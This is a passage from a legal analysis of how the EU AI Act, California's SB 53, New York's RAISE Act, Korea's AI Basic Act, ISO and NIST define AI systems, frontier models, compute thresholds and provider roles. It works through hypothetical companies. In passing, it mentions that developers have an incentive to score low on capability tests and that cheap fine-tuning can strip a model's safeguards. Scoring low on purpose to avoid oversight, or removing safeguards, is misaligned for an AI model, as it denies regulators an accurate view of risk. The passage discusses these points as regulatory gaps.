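The regression case matters most in the EU, where Annex III of the AI Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The European Commission's 2026 draft confirms that a system intended only to establish a credit score qualifies. The requirements on data, documentation and human oversight will normally apply to the lender's model if it is an AI system, but not otherwise.

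Logistic regression calculates the probability that a borrower will default as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x holds facts about the borrower, such as income and past late payments. People choose the form of the equation, and data on earlier borrowers determine only the weights w and the constant b.

Paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines excludes systems used to improve optimisation or to "accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". Some readers take this to exclude logistic regression altogether. ICCL reads it as excluding regression only when it is used to speed up optimisation, citing paragraph 45, which contrasts better computational performance with changes to a system's decision-making model. On this reading, a credit-scoring model that uses logistic regression is covered because it makes decisions about people.

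ICCL's reading fits the Commission's examples better, since those concern weather simulation and satellite bandwidth rather than decisions about individuals. It also makes more sense of Annex III, because excluding logistic regression would remove one of the most common ways of scoring borrowers. But paragraph 42 is badly written. It says the excluded models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, whereas under Recital 12 the capacity to infer is what goes beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin calls the guidelines confusing on this point and notes that fitting almost any machine learning model is a form of mathematical optimisation.

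Poretschkin's paper offers a way to compare borderline cases by asking how much of a system the data determine.

| Level | What the data determine | Example | AI system under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules | No |
| 1 | Numbers in a fixed formula | Plain logistic regression | Unclear; the guidelines may suggest not |
| 2 | A choice among set alternatives | Regression with automatic selection of variables | Unclear |
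| 3 | The structure of the model | Decision trees | Yes |
| 4 | The features the model uses as well | Large language models | Yes |

To test the scheme, the researchers built two logistic regression scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard divides each variable, such as income, into ranges and gives points for each range. For one scorecard, a decision-tree algorithm chose the ranges and another automatic procedure selected the variables. For the other, the researchers did both by hand with the help of statistics.

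The scorecards performed almost identically. Given a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter, the automated one would rank the defaulter as riskier 85.2% of the time and the manual one 85.0%. For one variable, the number of payments 30 to 59 days late, both used the same three ranges and assigned points that differed by at most one. Yet the automated scorecard is at level 3, so it counts as an AI system, while the manual one is at level 1, where the law is unclear.

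This is awkward for a law meant to protect borrowers, because two applicants could get nearly the same score from two lenders and only one might have the Act's protections, depending on whether a person or an algorithm set the income bands. Poretschkin also finds that replacing all the algorithm's ranges with human ones removes the capability to infer that the algorithm had added, although merging two similar ranges does not. Lenders could therefore change their legal position by redesigning the process, with little effect on the scores. The paper uses one small dataset, but the point does not depend on the dataset's size.

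A lender with an existing scorecard may have more time, because the rule for older high-risk systems described earlier would apply. The lender would still need to know whether the scorecard counts as an AI system before a major redesign.

#### Agents

AI agents are easier to classify. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that an agent satisfies every element of Article 3(1), even though the Act never defines "agent", and they classify it as a system, separate from the model it runs on. An agent also meets the broader ISO and NIST definitions, and any dispute is likely to be about who is responsible for it, not whether it is AI.

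Splitting an agent into parts does not change this. The European Commission's 2026 draft treats linked components as one AI system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. If Company B divided its recruitment tool into one agent that reads CVs, another that ranks candidates and a third that writes to them, it could not avoid the high-risk rules by arguing that each does only a minor task.

#### Bare weights and California's "model"

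A file of weights cannot generate anything until someone loads it into software, so Recital 97 of the AI Act does not treat a model as a system in itself. Sun and colleagues propose a similar distinction, under which only the trained parameters and architecture of today's neural networks would count as the model. Because the Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the publisher of a weights file may have duties without having supplied an AI system.

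SB 53 has no such division, since its definition of "artificial intelligence model" is close to the OECD and EU definitions of an AI system. California used the same wording in 2024 to define "artificial intelligence" in general, so the legislature seems to have reused that definition without adapting it to models.

This odd wording is unlikely to exempt developers that publish their model weights. Read literally, it might let a developer argue that publishing weights alone is not deploying a model, because a file is not a system and infers nothing. But elsewhere SB 53 defines model weights as parameters "in a frontier model", and its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification, copying or combination with other software, which describes an open-weight release well.

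It could instead extend their duties. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Suppose Developer A released its stronger model and later gave it tools to browse the web and run code, without changing the weights. Under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, A would have changed the system but not the model. But SB 53 treats the model itself as a "system", so a regulator could argue that A had modified the model and owed another report. A court might prefer the ordinary technical meaning, but a cautious developer would publish the report, since added tools can make a model more dangerous even when its weights stay the same.

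## Which texts cover general-purpose and frontier models, and where do they draw the line?

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act all have special rules for the most capable AI models, which they identify by training compute. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, and the others are 10^26. The laws also differ over which compute counts, and only the AI Act clearly allows a regulator to add a capable model that falls below the threshold. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework set no such threshold.

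### The voluntary documents

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations, so a company that trains one of the world's largest models follows the same clauses as one that runs a customer service chatbot, and each chooses controls to suit its own risks. The NIST framework works in much the same way. Neither adds provisions for models above a certain size.

The draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 on generative AI may give ISO a settled vocabulary for large models, but it would not set a threshold, because ISO/IEC 22989 only defines terms.

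NIST's generative AI profile deals with models more directly, and some of the risks it covers, such as help with making chemical or biological weapons, matter most for the most capable ones. But generative AI is a category based on what a model produces, not on how capable it is. The profile's suggested actions are open to both Developer A and the maker of a small image generator, so A has to check the statutes to learn when a model brings extra duties.

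### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that displays "significant generality", can perform a wide range of tasks and can be integrated into many different systems. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

A developer cannot measure "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) added a simpler test. A model normally counts as a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or generate images or video from text.

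The Commission based the figure on Recital 98 of the Act, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. For many large language models, developers can estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens comes to about 1.7×10^23 FLOP. If A's released model has 500 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens would bring it to 6×10^25.

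A model with more parameters does not always take more compute to train. The Commission lists eight unnamed models that informed its choice of threshold. One has 3.8 billion parameters but took only 7.5×10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but took 1.3×10^23 FLOP, which is above it, because its developer trained it on about eleven times as many tokens.

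The test is only indicative, and the Commission gives examples of models that pass it but are not GPAI models. One is a model that can produce speech in the form of lyrics but can only make music from text prompts. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still a GPAI model if it is unusually general.

The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. It raised the figure after deciding that its smaller example models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. The category is still large. The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP when the guidelines came out.

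In May 2026, the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had only the July 2025 version. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Providers of GPAI models must document how they built and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission exempts some open-source models from some of these requirements, unless they pose systemic risk.

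### Systemic risk: a presumption and a designation

The Act's higher category is the GPAI model with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a kind of large-scale harm, but under Article 51 a model enters the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

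The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run and to notify then if the estimate meets the threshold. A provider whose estimate is lower must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life.

A provider can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the category, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission reasons that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce.

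The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, whatever the model's training compute. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include benchmark results, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its number of business users. A provider must wait at least six months after designation before asking for a reassessment.

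Providers in this category must evaluate their models (including through adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The start of enforcement in August 2026 may have been gradual. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes answers published by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and planned to use formal powers where those were not enough.

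The Commission accepts that the level of capability meant by "most advanced" will rise over time, but the 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission changes it. As more developers pass that figure, the presumption will cover more models that are no longer near the frontier, and their providers will have to show this individually.

### The 10^26 laws

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model above the 10^26 threshold.

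Nannini and colleagues treat "foundation model" and "GPAI model" as largely synonymous, and a mainstream chatbot model is clearly both. The definitions differ slightly because California's depends on what the developer designed the model to do, while the EU's depends on what the model can do. A model that turned out more general than its developer intended might meet only the EU definition.

Both definitions exclude narrow models, however large. The Commission gives weather forecasting as an example. A model trained only on biological data would probably be excluded too, even if it could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. This would create a coverage gap if a developer trained a narrow model that was both dangerous and large enough to concern legislators.

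New York's definitions now match California's almost word for word, as the text published by the New York State Senate shows. The original RAISE Act instead covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models distilled from these models, meaning smaller models trained using a larger model or its outputs to have similar capabilities.

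Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree use the category "high-performance AI". According to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), this category covers AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP in total, and their operators may need a risk management plan and user protection measures covering the system's whole life.

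A system must meet more than a compute threshold to fall into the frontier category of South Korea's AI Basic Act. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act* describes several criteria that a system must meet at once, including the use of state-of-the-art technology, and Baker Botts found risk-based criteria alongside the compute threshold in a draft notice under the decree. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* expected only a very limited set of models to qualify. The act also has a separate category for "high-impact" uses, and the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall into both.

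ZwillGen and the Stimson Center both give the Korean threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a hardware speed far beyond any existing computer. Cooley describes it as the total number of operations used in training, which must be correct.

| Law | Category | Compute threshold | Other ways in or out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | GPAI model | More than 10^23 (indicative) | Depends in the end on how general the model is |
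| AI Act | GPAI model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 (presumption) | Provider can contest; Commission can designate models below the line |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Frontier model | More than 10^26 | None |
| Korean AI Basic Act | High-performance AI | At least 10^26 | System must also meet further criteria |

### Which compute counts

Developers of large language models usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large dataset. They then improve the model through post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers). Many also train on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one.

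The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, but its guidelines list several things they may leave out. SB 53 has only a short counting rule, which covers the original training run and the developer's later modifications. The RAISE Act repeats that rule.

| Compute spent on | Commission guidelines | California and New York |
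|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including samples the developer discards | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Need not count | Not mentioned |
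| Training helper models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red teaming | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Research experiments that only teach the staff something | Need not count | Not mentioned |

Korea's threshold is for "cumulative" compute, which suggests that post-training counts there too. It is unclear from that word alone whether compute used for synthetic data or distillation also counts.

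Whether a model counts as a frontier model in California can depend on how the compute used to generate synthetic data is treated. Suppose a developer spends 8×10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 1×10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2×10^25 on generating private synthetic data. The Commission's rules count all three, for a total of 1.1×10^26. In California, the developer could argue that generating data is not part of the "training run", which would reduce the total to 9×10^25, too little for a frontier model. A court might disagree, since the developer generated the data only to train on it. Until a court decides, the developer could report the higher figure to the Commission and rely on the lower one in California without misleading either regulator.

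The laws also differ on precision. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, which providers can base on the model's architecture, as in the formula above, or on the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not specify a margin of error.

### Developer A's released model, step by step

The table follows A's released model through training and a later upgrade, assuming that A first sold it in the EU after 2 August 2025. (Providers of GPAI models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.)

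| Point in the model's life | What A has to do |
|---|---|
| A plans a training run of 6×10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, since the model will pass 10^25 |
| The model passes 10^25 during training | Meet the EU duties for models with systemic risk |
| A releases it at 6×10^25 | Have the EU documentation, copyright policy and training summary in place; no transparency report in California |
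| A adds 5×10^25 of post-training, for a total of 1.1×10^26 | Publish a transparency report in California before or when it releases the upgraded model, and bring the model under its safety framework |

The last step changes little under EU law, where A must update its documentation and keep assessing risks as before. The Commission considers everything A does to the model after pre-training starts to be part of the same model's lifecycle.

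In California, the upgrade brings the model under SB 53. A's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A must also report critical safety incidents involving the model to the state within 15 days. For the earlier version, the legislature only encouraged such reports.

From January 2027, New York will have a similar rule for models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, but companies will have 72 hours to report an incident. If A offers the upgraded model in South Korea, it will also have to check the Korean criteria.

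A might pass the threshold without noticing. Developers often improve a model through many small updates. If A spent 5×10^24 FLOP on each one, the ninth would take the total past 10^26. Even if that update were no more significant than the eighth, A would need to publish a report before releasing it. The extra work is modest for A, which has another model above the threshold and already has a safety framework. A company of A's size with no other frontier model would have to write its framework then.

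### Distilled models and models just under the line

Suppose A now uses its strongest model, which it keeps in-house, to train a much smaller one. It generates a large private dataset of the big model's answers and pre-trains the small model on them, using 5×10^24 FLOP in all. The small model does almost as well as the big one on many tasks.

SB 53 fairly clearly requires no transparency report for the small model. Training it took a twentieth of the compute that would make it a frontier model, and a model trained from scratch is hard to describe as a modification of another one. The result under New York's law is the same. The original RAISE Act would have covered this model, but the legislature deliberately removed the clause.

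EU law is harder to apply. Under the Commission's rules, A counts the compute it used to generate the answers but not the compute it used to train the big model. The small model's total is between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, so it is a GPAI model but is not presumed to pose systemic risk.

Other passages in the guidelines suggest the opposite. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and treats a provider's later development of a model as part of that model's lifecycle. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the guidelines as counting the original model's compute toward distilled versions.

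That reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's list of exclusions, which covers the larger model's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The method of distillation probably matters. If A had built the small model by cutting down the big model's weights, it would have to include the compute used to train those weights, since the Commission counts the compute used to produce any weights a provider reuses. Training a new model from scratch on the big model's answers avoids this requirement.

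Under either reading, the Commission could designate the small model if it matched the most advanced ones, because Article 51 is ultimately about capability. The Commission would first have to learn how capable the model was, though, because the duty to notify depends on compute. California and New York have no such power, and their attorneys general cannot bring a model within the law just because it performs well.

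If a provider estimates its model's compute at 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold, the 30% margin means the true figure could be as high as 1.17×10^25. Later updates could also carry the model past the threshold. The Commission tells providers to track compute over the model's whole life, although Recital 111 of the Act refers to computation "prior to deployment", which might suggest that updates after release do not count.

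In the US, a developer could stop training a model at 9.5×10^25 operations and stay outside the state laws for that model. Splitting the training into stages would not keep it outside, because SB 53 counts later training by the same developer. SB 53 also defines a frontier developer to include a company that has begun training and intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold.

### The case for compute thresholds

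With a compute threshold, a company can work out before it starts training which rules will apply, because it has to reserve the hardware in advance.

Compute is also easy to check, which is partly why the European Commission chose it. Many developers, some of them small, need to find out whether the GPAI rules apply to them. Compute also combines model size and the amount of data in one figure, which is usually proportional to both. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one at present, and has left room to use benchmarks later.

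California's legislature had similar priorities. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it must favour ones that let developers know their status early, are simple to apply and can be verified by outsiders. A compute threshold meets the first two criteria well but is harder for outsiders to verify, because most of the relevant information is in the developer's own records.

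### The case against

Some critics say the thresholds go out of date and cover too many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the figure without new legislation.

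*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), published by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls Korea's compute threshold a blunt obligation and prefers oversight based on how systems perform. The criticism is fair, since two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability. But a rule based only on performance would not apply until the developer had tested the finished model, and the developer would have an incentive to get a low score.

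The other complaint is that thresholds miss dangerous models. Distillation lets a developer transfer much of a large model's ability to one far below the line. More efficient training methods also let capable models stay below it, and the EU does not count the compute that researchers spend finding those methods.

These complaints seem to call for opposite changes to the threshold because they assume different purposes for the law. If a law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, its threshold should rise as developers use more compute. If it is meant to cover any model that could help someone build a weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, because models can then reach the same dangerous level of ability with less compute. The AI Act and SB 53 both describe their targets as the most advanced models, but legislators justify the rules by citing specific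 harms.

No single compute threshold can serve both purposes for long. It would be better to use compute as a first filter, as LawAI recommends, and let a regulator act on capability. The AI Act already has this basic structure, because providers can contest its compute-based presumption and the Commission can designate models itself. But designation depends on the Commission finding capable models that nobody has to report to it.

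California and New York define frontier models by a training-compute threshold alone. The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes in its yearly reports, so changing the state's threshold would require a new law.

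## Who is the "provider", the "developer" or the "deployer"?

The AI Act puts most of its duties on "providers", while US state laws put theirs on "developers" and sometimes "deployers". ISO and NIST define their own roles, using some of the same words with different meanings. ISO's "AI provider" includes many companies that are not providers under the Act, and an ISO "AI customer" may be a deployer, a provider or neither. A company's role can also change after a product goes on sale, for example if it fine-tunes a model or starts using a chatbot for a new purpose.

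### The role lists

#### ISO and NIST

ISO/IEC 22989 has six main roles:

- AI provider: supplies products or services that use AI, including platforms on which other companies build
- AI producer: designs, develops, tests and deploys such products and services
- AI customer: uses an AI product or service itself or offers it to its own users
- AI partner: supports the others, for example as a data supplier, system integrator or auditor
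- AI subject: a person or organisation that an AI system affects
- relevant authority: a body such as a regulator.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine its own roles for the AI systems it develops, provides or uses. Advisera's *AI roles according to ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act* notes that an organisation can hold several roles at once. An auditor will check that the chosen roles make sense, but the choice has no legal effect.

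NIST uses a broader term, "AI actors", for everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life cycle, but no duty depends on the label. NIST sorts these actors mainly by task, such as design, deployment or testing, so the list includes individual specialists as well as companies.

#### The AI Act

The Act's definitions, as they appear in Osborne Clarke's copy, are narrower because they determine who must do what.

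| Role | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Provider | Whoever develops an AI system or GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether paid or free |
| Deployer | Whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes |
| Importer | Someone in the EU who places on the market a system bearing the name of a person or company from outside it |
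| Distributor | Anyone else in the supply chain who makes a system available on the EU market |
| Downstream provider | The provider of an AI system that integrates a model, whether its own or another company's |

The EU AI Act applies the term "deployer" only to AI systems, while "provider" also covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. A company that uses a GPAI model through a chatbot is therefore a deployer of the chatbot, not of the model.

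#### US state laws

The Texas act distinguishes developers, who make an AI system that someone offers or provides in the state, from deployers, who deploy one for use there. Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced, also divided duties between developers and deployers. Its definition of "developer" included companies that intentionally and substantially modified someone else's system.

SB 53 has no deployer role. A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. To be a "large frontier developer", it and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

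Affiliates are companies under common control, so a large group cannot escape the test by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The revenue of an outside investor that does not control the developer is not counted. All revenue of the developer and its affiliates counts, not only revenue from AI. A supermarket chain with sales of $600 million that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer, while a specialist laboratory with revenue of $400 million would not, even if its model were more dangerous. The laboratory would still have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

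The AI Act has no revenue test for who counts as a provider, although it makes some rules lighter for smaller companies.

#### The three companies

The table shows the roles of the companies in the running example, before B does any unusually heavy fine-tuning. The Texas row assumes that the companies also do business in Texas.

| Text | Developer A | Company B | Employer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI provider and producer | AI provider and producer, and A's customer | AI customer |
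| NIST framework | AI actor in design and development | AI actor in design, development and testing | AI actor in deployment and operation |
| AI Act | Provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk | Provider of a high-risk AI system, and a downstream provider | Deployer |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developer, because of its in-house model | None | None |
| Texas act | Probably a developer | Developer | Deployer |

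### Words that mislead

A consultancy that sells B's tool under B's name supplies an AI product, so ISO counts it as an AI provider. Under the Act it is a distributor, or an importer if B is based outside the EU and the consultancy is the first to place the tool on the EU market. Its main duty would then be to check that B has met its obligations, for example that the tool has the CE marking, which indicates conformity with EU law. If the consultancy assumed from its ISO role that it was also a provider under the Act, it might do far more than the Act requires, which is expensive but does no harm to job applicants. EN 18286, the European quality management standard, uses "provider" in the Act's narrower sense, so the word can mean different things on two certificates held by the same company.

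"Deploy" is more confusing. ISO lists deploying among the tasks of a producer. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to third parties, so A deploys its released model. Under EU law, selling access to the model does not make A a deployer, and the deployer of B's tool is C. A contract that made "the deployer" responsible for reporting incidents could therefore mean A or C, depending on which text the parties had in mind. The Texas definition is similarly unclear, since B arguably deploys a tool "for use" in the state by offering it there.

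#### Is an ISO customer a deployer?

Compliance guides often equate ISO's customer or user with the Act's deployer. Advisera, which sells training and compliance products, does so in a table. It also pairs ISO's provider with the Act's, but notes that the Act's definition is narrower. Guides probably equate users with deployers partly because the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act called the deployer a "user", a term the legislators later changed.

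The advice works for C, which buys a finished tool and uses it at work. It fails for B, which is A's customer but builds A's model into its own product and sells that product. If B classified itself as a deployer because its ISO documents describe it as a customer, it would miss the conformity assessment, the technical documentation and most of its other duties. Advisera warns that a company that customises or integrates a model may wrongly think it is only a user, but the table does not show this.

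The term "deployer" does not correspond exactly to "AI user" or "customer". Someone who uses a chatbot to write a birthday speech is an AI user but not a deployer, because the use is personal. A company that uses a system it built itself can be a deployer without being a customer, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

No official table seems to equate ISO's roles with the Act's. The annex to EN 18286 that refers to ISO/IEC 42001 matches clauses, not roles. Dhiman's close comparison of the two documents lists ISO's roles but does not pair them with the Act's. A company is safer working out its role separately for each product and each law or standard.

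### How a company becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1) of the Act, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes over the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

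A company that puts its own brand on B's tool can agree with B that B will keep doing the compliance work, because the first rule lets contracts allocate the obligations differently.

A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. B can therefore keep routine updates from counting as substantial modifications by describing them in advance.

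Agents that change as they work are harder to classify. Nannini and colleagues do not consider it a substantial modification when an agent chooses among documented tools, if the provider foresaw and tested that behaviour. Learning that updates the model's weights after release may be a substantial modification, and they consider unforeseen drift, such as an agent finding new ways to combine its tools, the hardest case. Article 25 applies to a party that makes a modification, so drift alone would probably leave B as the provider. C would be in a weaker position if it had retrained the tool on its own hiring records against B's instructions.

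#### The original provider's duties

When someone else becomes the provider of an AI system, the original provider loses that role for that system but must help the new one. *Article 25*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, shows that the Digital Omnibus specified what this help includes. Where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing.

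However, the original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

Suppose C stops using B's tool and instead pastes CVs into a general chatbot sold by A, asking it to rank the applicants. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) concludes that this kind of use would likely change the system's intended purpose and make the deployer the system's provider. C would then need a conformity assessment for a system it did not build. If A's terms clearly ruled out high-risk uses, Article 25(2) would give C no right to A's help.

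This is an allocation gap, since the duty falls on a company that probably cannot perform it, but the legislators created it on purpose. Without the exception, A would have to support every customer that ignored its terms. C can avoid the problem by going back to B's tool. Applicants lose protection only if C breaks the law by continuing without performing the duty.

A may need more than a vague disclaimer. Nannini and colleagues consider it insufficient to state generically that a platform is not for high-risk use if customers could easily use it that way. They recommend naming the excluded uses and also blocking them technically.

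#### The one-third rule for models

Article 25 covers high-risk systems, while the Commission's July 2025 guidelines have a separate rule for "downstream modifiers", companies that change a GPAI model someone else has released. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission assumes a significant change if the modifier uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original.

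According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it should use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other GPAI models.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the rule does not apply to the original provider, so A could use 50% more compute on its model without it counting as a new model.

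A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the model's developer keeps the model duties unless it explicitly excludes distribution in the EU. If it does, the guidelines pass those duties to the company that builds the model into a system and sells it there. If A excluded the EU and B sold its tool there anyway, B would have to document the training of a model it did not train.

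### B fine-tunes A's model

A's released model took 6×10^25 FLOP to train, so under the rule of thumb a modifier becomes a model provider at a third of that, or 2×10^25 FLOP. B first spends 1×10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning, a sixth of the original compute. It does not become a model provider, but it is still the provider of its recruitment tool.

That result holds only if B knows or can estimate A's figure. Otherwise, the threshold falls to about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. B's fine-tuning used three times that much compute, so it would make B a model provider.

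The Act requires A to give its training compute to the AI Office on request, but not to B. The information that model providers must give companies building on their models includes the number of parameters but not the training compute. If B could also find out roughly how much text A used for training, it could estimate the compute from the two figures. It would be simpler for B to ask for the compute figure in its contract with A.

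Now suppose B spends 2.5×10^25 FLOP, about 42% of the original. B passes the threshold and is presumably the provider of the modified model. Including the compute used to train the original model, B's total is 8.5×10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the modified model poses systemic risk and B must notify the Commission.

A keeps its own duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the modifier and the original provider may both have to comply. Orrick adds that the modifier's obligations are limited to its modification, so B would document its own data and training but not A's. This limit seems harder to apply to safety testing, because B cannot tell whether its changes have made the model dangerous without testing the whole model.

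The table lists the main duties in both cases. Those tied to the high-risk tool start on 2 December 2027.

| Text | Who | Owes what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A | Information about the model, and other help agreed in writing | B |
| AI Act | A | Notification, documentation on request and reports of serious incidents involving its model | Commission |
| AI Act | B | Instructions for use and information on the tool's limits | C |
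| AI Act | B | Proof that the tool complies, when asked | National authorities |
| AI Act | B, only at 2.5×10^25 FLOP | Notification and the duties of a model provider | Commission |
| AI Act | C | Relevant findings from monitoring the tool, and immediate notice of serious incidents | B; for incidents, also any importer or distributor and the authorities |
| AI Act | C | Notice that it uses the tool | Applicants, and any affected workers and their representatives |
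| SB 53 | A | Safety framework | The public |
| SB 53 | A | Summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any certified company | Evidence that its management system meets the standard | Its auditor |
| NIST framework | Nobody | Nothing binding | – |

C also has duties that it owes to no one in particular, such as assigning competent people to oversee the tool and keeping its logs for at least six months.

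SB 53 requires nothing from B in either case. Even with the larger amount of fine-tuning, the model's total training compute is 8.5×10^25 operations, which is below the state's threshold, and B used only part of that compute itself.

#### What the rule misses

Because the threshold is relative, it rises with the compute used to train the original model. If A released its in-house model, which took 2×10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold for modifiers would be about 6.7×10^25 FLOP. B could then use more compute to modify that model than A used to train its current public one and still not count as a model provider under the rule of thumb.

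Modifiers of very large models may therefore fall outside both regimes. If B used 2.5×10^25 operations to modify the stronger model, it would stay below the EU's one-third threshold. It would not be a frontier developer in California either, because it had not used more than 10^26 operations itself. A would have reported on its own version, but neither rule would require a report on B's. The high-risk rules would still protect applicants if B used the modified model in its recruitment tool, but they would not apply if B sold it as an ordinary chatbot.

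Compute is also a poor measure of some of the most worrying changes. A company can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission's underlying test, whether the modification significantly changes systemic risk, could cover this, but a modifier that looked only at the compute figure would conclude that it didn't need to do anything. Nannini and colleagues note that critics call the threshold both too broad and too narrow.

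*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes a finer division into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. This would describe B better than a single label, since B is both a fine-tuner and an integrator. The Act has no separate role for fine-tuners, so a company that only fine-tunes a model has to rely on the one-third rule to determine whether it is a provider.

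### Tools that an agent calls at run time

Suppose B turns its product into an agent that checks applicants' qualifications in an online register, searches the web for their published work and books interviews through a calendar service. The register wrongly lists a nurse's licence as expired, and the agent rejects her.

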